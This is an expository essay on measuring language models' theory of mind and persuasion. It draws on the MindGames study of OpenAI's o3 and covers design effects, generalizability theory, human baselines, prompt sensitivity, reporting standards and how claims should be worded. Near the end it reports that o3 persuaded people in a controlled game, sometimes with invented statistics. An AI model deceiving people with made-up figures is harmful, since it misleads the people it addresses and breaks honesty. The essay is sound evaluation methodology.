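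Predictions make an unexpected result harder to explain away. Before Experiment 2, Moore and colleagues registered a prediction that people would again beat o3 in HIDDEN. The prediction failed, so readers could see that the finding from Experiment 1 had not carried over. An evaluator can make such predictions more precise by giving numbers. If o3 fails only because it doesn't ask, then pairing it with a program that states its own preferences should raise o3's HIDDEN score most of the way from 6 per cent to the 65 per cent it reached in REVEALED. A rise to only 15 per cent would count against that explanation.

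Without the re-scoring, which gave Experiments 1 and 2 a common measure, nobody would know that the winning conversations would have failed with the program. A study by He and colleagues provides an even cleaner example. They replayed Werewolves without its discussion phase, keeping the same models, roles and seats, and the werewolves' success rate rose from 56 to 73 per cent. But removing the discussion also removed the players' chance to reason in writing before they voted, so the researchers ran a third version in which each player wrote down its reasoning privately. The werewolves' success rate was still 69 per cent, which suggests that most of the increase came from losing what the other players said.

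Changing one feature at a time can miss features that matter only together. For example, a polite request to agree may work only on a target that faces a tie and can settle it either way. To test a suspected combination of two features, the evaluator needs four versions: one with neither change, two with one change each, and one with both. With a programmed target, running all four takes little more than computing time.

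How far to relax control depends on the claim being tested. The first change may be enough to show that a model can use information about its partner. But to show that a model can persuade a bank's customers to take out a bad loan, an evaluator needs a final version with people like those customers, making a choice that matters to them.

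## How much uncertainty a score carries

Even a test with the right people and a realistic choice gives only an estimate. Other stories, a reworded prompt or a new group of participants would produce a slightly different score. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95 per cent margin. If they repeated the study many times, about 95 per cent of the scores would fall within the margin of the true value. The simplest calculation treats every item as a separate piece of evidence, which makes the margin too small when items share a story.

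### Many items from few stories

BigToM's 5,000 items come from only 200 stories, with 25 items each. If a model answered 80 per cent of the items correctly and the items were independent, the 95 per cent margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5,000), or 1.1 percentage points.

They aren't independent, because a model that misreads Noor's coffee shop may get most of the questions about her wrong. The effective sample size is the number of independent items that would give the same precision:

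Effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of items, m is the number per story, and r is the correlation between a model's results on two items from the same story. If r is 0, all 5,000 items count. If r is 1, the model gets either all or none of a story's items right, and the 5,000 items count as only 200. With an illustrative r of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2, so the 5,000 items count as about 610 and the margin grows to 3.2 points. Survey statisticians call the divisor the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of cultural values, applies the same reasoning to language models.

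Writing more items for the same stories soon stops helping. With an r of 0.3, even an unlimited number of items about these 200 stories would be worth no more than 667 independent ones (200 / 0.3). The same 5,000 items spread over 1,000 stories would be worth about 2,270.

The effect of related questions on the margin of error varies widely between tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared the simple margin with one that allows for groups of related questions. On MGSM, which asks each of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the corrected margin was 1.88 times as large, which implies an r of about 0.28. It was 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. An evaluator therefore has to measure the correlation instead of assuming it. When every story has the same number of items,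 the easiest method is to average the model's results within each story and calculate the margin from the 200 averages.

The margin of error can also be small because a model applies the same faulty rule to every question. A model that always names an object's real location scores exactly 50 per cent on every story with equal numbers of true-belief and false-belief questions, so its average across such stories is extremely precise.

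When two models are tested on the same stories and tend to fail on the same ones, the difference between their scores varies less than it would if they had answered separate sets. Miller therefore recommends analysing the difference between the models' scores on each question. If those scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the overall difference is half what it would be with separate sets.

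### The case of five scenarios

MindGames has even fewer cover stories. Each model played 200 games per condition, 40 in each of five scenarios. Suppose that a persuader's success rate varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard error of the average is then 10 / √5, or 4.5 points. With only five scenarios, the multiplier for a 95 per cent margin rises from 1.96 to 2.78, because five numbers give a poor estimate of how much scenarios vary. This makes the margin about 12 points. Playing 4,000 games in each scenario would make the five averages very precise, but the margin would still be about 12 points. With 20 scenarios, it would be less than 5 points.

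If the gap between people and a model varies by 10 points from one scenario to the next, the same margin applies to the gap. The 11-point lead that people had over o1-preview in HIDDEN might then disappear with new cover stories, while o3's 43-point lead over people in REVEALED would remain. The actual variation may well be smaller, since Moore and colleagues report the same trends in all five scenarios, including o1-preview's poor performance in HIDDEN.

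The statistical models include random intercepts for scenarios, which allow some scenarios to be harder than others for every persuader. They don't allow the gap between people and the language model to vary by scenario. That would need another term, and five scenarios are too few to estimate it well.

The standard corrections also tend to underestimate uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 groups, according to *GYROval*. In studies that treat 11 to 20 language models as the groups, a test meant to have a 5 per cent risk of a false positive has a risk of 8 to 12 per cent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also argues against the usual margins of error for small tests, even when corrected for groups, and examines a Bayesian alternative in which each group of questions has its own accuracy.

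### Whether scenarios are a random sample

The 12-point margin is calculated as if the five scenarios were a random sample of those the researchers might have used. The psychologist Herbert Clark made the classic argument for this approach in 1973. Language researchers at the time would show people a few dozen words and test whether the result would hold for other people, but not whether it would hold for other words. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. If a few of the chosen words are unusual, a result that appears in every participant may still not appear with other words.

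The error can be large. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases false positives were at least ten times as common as they should have been. They also found that Clark's corrected tests were too strict when the materials differed little from one another, which would make real effects easier to miss.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny extended the argument in 2012 to social psychology, where an experiment may use only a handful of photographs or short stories. They recommended statistical models that treat both people and materials as samples. In 2022 Tal Yarkoni argued that tasks, instructions and research sites vary too, and that psychologists routinely make claims far broader than their statistics support.

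The obvious objection is that researchers don't sample their scenarios from a defined population. Moore and colleagues, for example, didn't draw AI policy and school lunches from a list of all possible topics. In *How to deal with 'the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999) defended a different remedy, matching the materials across conditions or using the same ones in each. In Schuurman's (2011) summary of this argument, careful matching greatly reduces the bias that worried Clark, and Clark's correction is needed only when matching is impossible or doubtful.

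People and o3 were matched on the same five cover stories, so a story's difficulty alone couldn't favour either of them. But matching doesn't show whether o3 would keep its lead on a sixth story. An evaluator who treats the stories as fixed can claim a result only for those five. Generalising further requires assuming either that other stories would give the same result or that they would vary about as much as these do, and the second assumption is much more plausible.

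The critics are still right that the wider margin of error has limits, because all five MindGames scenarios ask for a choice among policy proposals. A margin calculated from them can't be applied to other kinds of persuasion, such as persuading a friend to see a doctor.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) estimate two kinds of accuracy separately in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the items in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of items they represent. The two estimates may be almost identical even when their margins of error differ greatly.

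### Splitting the variation into parts

Stories are only one reason a score might have come out differently. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variation in scores among all the sources a researcher can identify. In a test like MindGames, these would be the scenarios, the wording of the prompt, the target, chance differences between runs, and the tested models themselves. The evaluator wants to measure the variation between models and treats the rest as error.

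Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains the method in two steps. The researcher first runs a small study that combines the sources in every possible way, for example by giving each model every scenario with every prompt, and estimates how much variation each source contributes. These estimates then predict how dependable a larger test would be. The dependability coefficient is the share of the variation that reflects real differences:

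Φ = variance between models / (variance between models + error variance)

A value of 1 means that the scores contain no error, and 0 means that they contain nothing else. The error from each source shrinks as the test includes more examples of it. The following invented figures, in squared percentage points, ignore combined effects such as a prompt that fails in only one scenario:

| Source | Variance | Divide by |
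|---|---|---|
| Models | 400 | – |
| Scenarios | 100 | number of scenarios |
| Prompts | 60 | number of prompts |
| Targets | 60 | number of targets |
| Single games | 2,000 | total number of games per model |

With five scenarios, one prompt, one target and 200 games, the error variance is 20 + 60 + 60 + 10 = 150, so Φ = 400 / 550, or 0.73. The next table compares this with other designs.

| Scenarios | Prompts | Targets | Games per model | Φ |
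|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 200 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 200 | 0.89 |

Playing ten times as many games barely improves the first design, but spreading the original 200 over more scenarios, prompts and targets helps a great deal. Repeating one setup can therefore give false confidence. In Kishore's simulated example, repeated runs of the same model and prompt agreed at about 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement, but the dependability of a single rating was only 0.67 after accounting for other acceptable prompts and models.

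The evaluator has to decide which versions of the test are interchangeable. Versions that differ only in the wording of the MindGames program's replies probably are, but a version with a program isn't interchangeable with one that uses a person. Their results support different claims, and averaging them would hide the follow-up's most important finding.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied the theory to real language models. In one study, three model judges rated whether 141 responses from other models were safe. Differences involving the judges accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in the average rating, while the wording of the prompt by itself accounted for less than 0.5 per cent. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the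 cost. Increasing the number of prompts to five and repeating every rating eight times would cut it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the cost.

On MMLU, by contrast, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance. A theory-of-mind test with fixed options probably resembles MMLU in this respect and needs more stories, while one with free answers may need more judges. MindGames in effect has a single judge, because it uses only GPT-4o to determine which facts a message has disclosed.

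Messing also found that more data can make a misleading margin of error worse. In simulations based on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, margins that relied on one judge and one prompt were meant to contain the right value 95 per cent of the time. With 2,000 comparisons they did so only 78 per cent of the time, because they had narrowed around the answer that judge and prompt would give.

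A highly dependable score may still measure the wrong thing. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 language models to rate the teaching in transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. The models agreed with one another more than with expert raters. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15 per cent of the error when the models' ratings were compared with how much pupils learned, and averaging over more models can't remove a mistake they all make.

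### Who the human comparison group is

A claim that a model does better or worse than people also depends on which people were tested. The 124 persuaders in MindGames lived in the United States and had each completed between 1,000 and 10,000 earlier tasks on Prolific, with an approval rate of at least 95 per cent. Scores from such experienced online workers may not hold for adults in general. They earned the equivalent of $15 an hour, plus a dollar for each success, and the bonus averaged 82 cents.

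Pay can motivate people only if they have a realistic chance of earning it. In the first experiment with human targets, the average bonus for targets was 9 cents, so fewer than one in ten ever earned a dollar. This is partly because the persuaders had good reason to hide the facts that would have led targets to the best choice.

Moore and colleagues excluded games in which a person wrote fewer than ten characters per message, spent less than five seconds on each turn or didn't finish. These rules exclude careless players, but not conscientious ones who misunderstood the instructions, as the researchers suspected many did. A short quiz before the first game would help to check whether players understood the rules. The score of everyone who read the instructions is the fairer comparison with a model given the same text, while the score of those who passed the quiz is closer to what people can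 do once they understand the task.

The human average of 29 per cent in HIDDEN is particularly hard to interpret because individual scores had two peaks, one low and one high. The next table shows how two very different groups of 100 people, with each person playing five games, could have the same average.

| | All 100 people have a 29% chance in each game | 35 people have an 80% chance and 65 have a 1.5% chance |
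|---|---|---|
| Average score | 29% | 29% |
| Expected number who win no games | 18 | 60 |
| Expected number who win all five | fewer than 1 | 11 |

In the second group, people beat o3's 6 per cent on average, but most individuals do worse than o3. The real scores resemble this group more than the first, although the two peaks may be exaggerated because people completed only 3.2 games on average, and anyone who played just one could score only 0 or 100 per cent. Moore and colleagues leave open whether the spread reflects ability, understanding of the task or something else. They suggest checking whether good players also do well on other tests of theory of mind.

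Results from games played by the same person are also correlated, like those from items in the same story. People played an average of 3.2 games each. If the correlation were 0.5, to take an illustrative value, the 202 human games in HIDDEN would be equivalent to about 96 independent games, and the margin of error around the human score of 29 per cent would grow from 6 to 9 percentage points. The 2025 analysis probably overstated the precision of the human score, because it allowed for differences between scenarios but not between people. The follow-up allowed for both.

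### A dated model and an exact prompt

o3's 200 games in each condition provide a lot of evidence about o3 but very little about language models in general. They don't cover every version of o3 either, because the follow-up used the one dated 16 April 2025, and companies can update a model without changing the name users see. o3 also did worse than o1-preview in both conditions, so scores don't always rise from one model to the next.

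A score can depend on the prompt as much as on the model. In HIDDEN, o1-preview scored about 20 per cent without an example of a winning game and 60 per cent after seeing one. The 60 per cent comes from only 20 games, so its margin of error runs from roughly 39 to 78 per cent, but even the lower end is well above 20 per cent. A report that o1-preview "scores 20 per cent" is therefore incomplete unless it also describes the instructions the model received.

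Leaving one instruction out of a prompt can greatly change a score. Messing tested four versions of the MMLU prompt that gave accuracies between 83.9 and 85.3 per cent, with prompts accounting for 2.7 per cent of the variance. A fifth version left out the request to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded it because counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts to 70 per cent. An evaluator who had used only the fifth version could easily have concluded that the models lacked knowledge.

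For agents, the surrounding software, often called a harness, has a similar effect. It supplies the instructions and tools and controls when the model may act again. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on computer tasks. The published margins of error allowed only for repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. When the margins also allowed for different tasks and harnesses, they separated none of the pairs.

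Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word, makes repeated answers more alike but doesn't remove the uncertainty in its score. The answers still depend on the prompt, and Miller warns that the setting can change the score itself. Suppose a model would answer a true-or-false question correctly two times in three. At temperature zero, it will give the right answer every time, so the test no longer distinguishes this question from one that the model always gets right.

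Small gaps in the record can make a result impossible to repeat exactly. The 2025 MindGames paper dates its GPT-4o version 2 November 2024 in the text and 20 November 2024 in a table. Kishore recommends keeping the version, the date of access and the raw outputs, and using open-weight models where possible, because nobody can withdraw or change a downloaded copy. A later team can then run the old model beside the new one to find out whether a different score comes from the model or from the test setup.

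## What to report and what evidence each claim needs

Other teams need a test's published details to repeat it, and readers need them to judge what a score supports. *Measuring what Matters*, a November 2025 review of 445 benchmarks by Andrew Bean and colleagues, examined how well benchmark papers provide these details.

### What the review of 445 benchmarks found

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini cut those to 522. A team of 29 experts read the 522, kept 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

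Of the 445 papers, 78.2 per cent defined the ability they meant to measure, but the experts considered 47.8 per cent of those definitions contested. Constructed tasks featured in 40.7 per cent of the benchmarks; the review's example is a theory-of-mind test in which the model reads invented conversations and answers questions about what the speakers believe. Only 16.0 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to was offered in 53.4 per cent, and 31.2 per cent compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, as Moore and colleagues did when they replaced their program with people.

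Some of these figures depend on judgement. Two reviewers independently assessed a random sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from random answers and 1 is complete agreement. That is equivalent to agreeing on about 76 per cent of papers for a question with two possible answers, or about 64 per cent for one with four. Reviewers probably find it harder to agree on whether a definition is "contested" than on whether a paper contains a statistical test. The review also covers only conference papers published up to 2024, so it leaves out most companies' internal tests.

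A test borrowed from psychology may not have been validated. Wang and colleagues report that only 20.2 per cent of 220 theory-of-mind measures for children came with any information about their validity or reliability.

### Eight recommendations applied to social reasoning

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. The table applies them to a test built from stories like Sally's.

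| Recommendation | What an evaluator could do |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Say that the test covers beliefs about where things are, and leaves out desires and emotions |
| Measure only that ability | Add control questions about memory and about what each character can see |
| Use representative items | List the kinds of false belief that the claim covers, and write stories for each kind |
| Acknowledge reused material | Name the older test that the stories come from, and report scores on both versions |
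| Prepare for contamination | Keep at least one whole template private |
| Use statistics | Base the margin of error on independent stories |
| Analyse the errors | Check whether one simple rule would produce the same wrong answers |
| Justify the test's validity | Explain why the score should predict anything about conversations with people |

A private template matters because a model may have learned the plot of a public one. Error analysis depends on the design of the test. If the only containers are a basket and a box, every wrong answer to the false-belief question names the marble's real location, so researchers can learn very little from the errors. Adding a third container, which another character wrongly believes holds the marble, would let researchers tell whether the model is ignoring beliefs or confusing one character's belief with another's.

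Bean and colleagues apply their advice to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but want more clarity when people treat the scores as evidence of logical reasoning. People make the same kind of leap when they treat scores on Sally stories as evidence of "theory of mind".

They don't expect every benchmark to follow every recommendation. They suggest printing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each item skipped.

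### Stating the limits of a result

The psychologists Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) proposed in *Constraints on Generality (COG)* that every empirical paper include a statement of the people, materials and procedures to which its authors expect the findings to apply. If the participants were students at one university, the authors would report that in the methods section and use this statement to say whether they expect the same result from all students, or all adults, and why.

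The reason for a generalisation can be direct evidence or a theory, but Simons and colleagues want readers to treat a generalisation based only on theory as not yet supported. Moore and colleagues' study shows why, because they predicted that people would beat o3 at persuading human targets in HIDDEN and the prediction failed.

The statement should cover known limits and those an expert would suspect, including any that depend on the date of the study. It doesn't have to cover every conceivable limit. It should also list what another team must keep the same in a direct replication. If that team changes something else and gets a different result, it has found a new limit.

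The Society for Personality and Social Psychology encourages authors to write constraints on generality statements. In its *guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section*, it asks them to describe the intended population clearly and, if they want to generalise, to discuss how nationality, culture or social status might affect the findings.

For a language model, the version and the prompt take the place of the participants' background. A statement for o3's games against the programmed target might read:

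> These results describe the version of OpenAI's o3 dated 16 April 2025, with default settings, one set of instructions and no example games. They should hold for other games from the same generator, because the games tested were a random sample of its output. They may also hold for other policy topics, since the rules don't depend on the topic, but the evidence comes from only five. The target answers direct questions, volunteers nothing, believes every disclosure and keeps its earlier choice in a tie. A direct replication should keep these rules, the instructions and the limit of eight messages. The low score in HIDDEN does not extend to human targets, whom o3 persuaded in about half of such games. It may not extend to games with a menu of moves or a worked example, or to later models. The human comparison scores come from experienced online workers in the United States.

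Simons and colleagues also recommend a standard closing sentence saying that the authors know of no other characteristics that the result depends on. MindGames would need to qualify that sentence, because GPT-4o classified the messages and a different classifier might change the scores.

### Reporting standards for AI evaluations

Several groups have published standards for AI evaluations since 2025. The most relevant to claims about ability is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which comes from research on dangerous capabilities. It lists what a company should disclose when it tests whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

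STREAM calls for reports to include the exact model version, an example item, the number of items, the scoring method, the uncertainty, and a comparison with people or another suitable baseline. They should also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the ability, what would falsify the conclusion, and whether anyone involved disagreed with it. Companies can use STREAM to write the reports they publish with new models, and outsiders can use it to grade them. Evaluators of social reasoning could adopt nearly all of it unchanged.

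Government bodies have concentrated on how to run the tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* set out draft voluntary practices and was open for comment until 31 March 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft and is meant for outside organisations that test models. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan.

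Under the guidance, evaluators should define what they are measuring before they start, and keep complete logs along with the model version, provider, prompts and settings. They should also report any output in which a model mentions being tested, and discuss how this might affect the results. The guidance explicitly does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still conclude too much from a score. According to the guidance, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

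Other researchers have designed standard reporting forms. *EvalCards* (2025) bases its format on a review of common reporting failures and their consequences. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically gathers published information and flags what is missing, so evaluators don't have to fill in another form.

An automatic system checked about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing. The typical benchmark had 10.7 per cent of the documentation that the system checked for. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, the results came from a single party, so readers usually couldn't compare a score with anyone else's. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores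 differed by more than the system's 5 per cent threshold in about half the cases. These figures may exaggerate the gaps in reporting, because an automatic system can miss details in an appendix. Even so, most evaluators evidently still don't report the basics, despite having more standards to follow.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

None of these standards specifies how much evidence a claim about social reasoning needs. The table below suggests a minimum for each of the six claims set out earlier, based on the problems already described.

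| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model answered 90 of these 100 items correctly | The items, answer key, prompt, model version and raw answers | A mistake in the key or the marking |
| It answers about 90 per cent of stories of this kind correctly | A definition of the kind, a fair sample of it, and a margin of error based on independent stories | A clearly different score on a new sample of the same kind |
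| It can reason about false beliefs | Success on matched controls and on an unfamiliar template, after checks for likely shortcuts | A simple rule that gives the same right and wrong answers |
| It cannot reason about false beliefs | Failure with varied prompts and in an easier format, on a task known to be solvable | Reliable success under any fair conditions |
| It takes people's false beliefs into account in conversation | Conversations with people who hold a false belief and with similar people who don't, without telling the model which is which | The same replies to both groups |
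| It will do so in a company's product | A trial of the finished product with its actual users, repeated after major updates | Users' mistakes regularly going uncorrected |

A claim that a model notices misunderstandings in conversation needs a comparison group of users who have not misunderstood. Suppose a bank's chatbot reminds every customer that an account has a monthly fee. The reminder will correct everyone who misread the letter about fees, even if the chatbot takes no account of what customers believe. Including customers who read the letter correctly would show that they get the same reminder. The bank may be happy with the reminder, but it can't cite it as evidence that the chatbot notices misunderstandings.

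An evaluator who claims "theory of mind" instead of "reasoning about false beliefs" needs more evidence than the table lists. Freiesleben would also want evidence that the scores relate to other abilities as expected.

### What a claim of absence needs

A claim that a model lacks an ability needs proof that the task can be solved. MindGames has this, because some people won every game they played. A better check would be to write the short question-asking program described earlier and have it play every game through the same message classifier. If it won only 90 per cent of them, faults in the test would be making even a perfect player lose the rest.

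The evaluator also has to try different prompts to give the model a fair chance. The International Network points out that a prompt that doesn't suit a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. It recommends tuning prompts on one set of items and reporting the score on another that nobody has looked at during tuning. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80 per cent of the items for tuning and 20–30 per cent for the final score. MindGames can generate thousands of games, so neither set has to be small, but the final set should include cover stories not used in tuning.

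A prompt can also help the model too much. An example game in which the persuader asks about preferences shows the model the strategy that HIDDEN is meant to test. Evaluators should therefore report what help each prompt gave alongside the resulting score.

Testing a model in an easier format helps identify what it lacks. O1-preview succeeded when given the MindGames menu, so a report can't claim that it lacks the ability altogether, only that it seldom asked questions on its own. Moore and colleagues tried the menu in a 2025 study that didn't include o3, so the same evidence is missing for o3.

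Finally, a result that isn't significantly above chance doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. The evaluator should also report the highest success rate consistent with the data. A model that loses all 20 games could still have a true success rate as high as 14 per cent, the one-sided 95 per cent limit. Losing all 200 games would lower that limit to 1.5 per cent. O3 won 6 per cent of 200 games, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 3 to 10 per cent if the games are independent. Variation between cover stories would widen the interval.

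### Rewriting a claim about planning theory of mind

"Language models lack planning theory of mind" is close to what Moore and colleagues concluded in 2025. It covers every language model, including ones that didn't exist at the time, and it names an ability where the evidence is a score in one game. A version that the follow-up study supports would be:

A study published in February 2026 tested OpenAI's o3 (16 April 2025 version) in 200 persuasion games across five policy scenarios. In each game, o3 had to get a programmed target to choose one particular proposal out of three, without being told what the target knew or liked. The target answered direct questions but volunteered nothing. The model won 6 per cent of the games (95 per cent interval roughly 3 to 10 per cent), compared with at most 7.5 per cent expected from disclosing facts at random.

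The next sentence should say that o3 won 65 per cent of games when it had the information about the target, because a reader might otherwise think that o3 couldn't follow the rules. If the paper also discusses persuasion in general, it should add that o3 persuaded human targets in 51 per cent of 43 games in HIDDEN.

An abstract or headline has no room for all this, but it can still be accurate: "O3 rarely won a persuasion game when it had to find out what a programmed partner wanted." This names the model and the task without making a claim about what o3 can't do.

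The rewritten claim would also stay true if a model released in 2027 won 90 per cent of the same games, which would make the original claim false. Someone could still challenge the rewritten claim by rerunning the same version of o3 and getting a very different score, or by finding errors in the game records.

Writing out the numbers also prevents confusion. The 2025 paper gives inconsistent scores for o1-preview, and a line giving wins and games played would have shown which was right.

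### Objections to stricter reporting

One objection is that detailed reporting slows research, and that models change so quickly that a careful report may be out of date by the time it appears. Reuel and colleagues agree that forms and checklists are a burden and that evaluators have been reluctant to use them. McCaslin and colleagues reply that a common standard can save time because people working under pressure no longer have to decide what to include. They provide a three-page template.

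That reply works well for prompts, settings and model versions, which the evaluator already has on file. It works less well for human partners or new templates, which take weeks to arrange. An evaluator who can't arrange these can still publish a score on a fixed set of items, as long as the claim is limited to those items. Only stronger claims require evidence from human partners or new templates.

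Another objection is that researchers can meet a reporting standard without making the test any better. STREAM judges only the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a carefully documented test can still have weaknesses. The paper presents a test of social intelligence set in Chinese contexts. Twenty-three experts helped define the abilities, and 12 evaluators checked all 137 items. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 75.1 per cent and 14 people averaged 70.4 per cent, a difference the paper reports as highly significant.

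However, their test has 26.9 degrees of freedom, a number that depends on how many separate scores it compares. Five models and 14 people would allow at most 17. The figure fits 15 model scores, which suggests that the analysis counted three runs of each model as three different models. The benchmark also divides social intelligence into 34 narrow abilities, with an average of only four questions each. Its finding that models are weak in three of them is therefore probably based on about a dozen questions.

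A checklist would not have prevented either problem. But readers can find both because Qi and colleagues reported the number of runs, items and participants, which is the best answer to the objection. Standards that ask for something specific are also harder to satisfy with empty phrases. "More research is needed" fits any paper, whereas a statement that the result should hold for other policy topics can turn out to be wrong.

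The most serious objection is that readers may miss a warning among so many qualifications. O3 persuaded people in about half of its HIDDEN games, sometimes with invented figures. A paper that opens with the small sample, the excluded games and the artificial setting could leave a regulator thinking there is nothing to worry about. Waiting for all the evidence could also delay a warning until after people have been harmed.

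It helps to state the finding first and its limits straight after. "O3 invented statistics while persuading people in a controlled game" is more precise, and more alarming, than a vague statement about persuasive AI. It also needs less evidence than a company's assurance that its model cannot mislead people, which is a claim that a capability is absent. McCaslin and colleagues note that some companies report only results from models with safeguards switched on, which may make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

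If the details would be dangerous to publish, for instance because they would help someone misuse the model, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that body in the report. A research team that finds early signs of harm can publish them, labelled as preliminary. A regulator may reasonably act on a possibility, provided the report doesn't present it as established.
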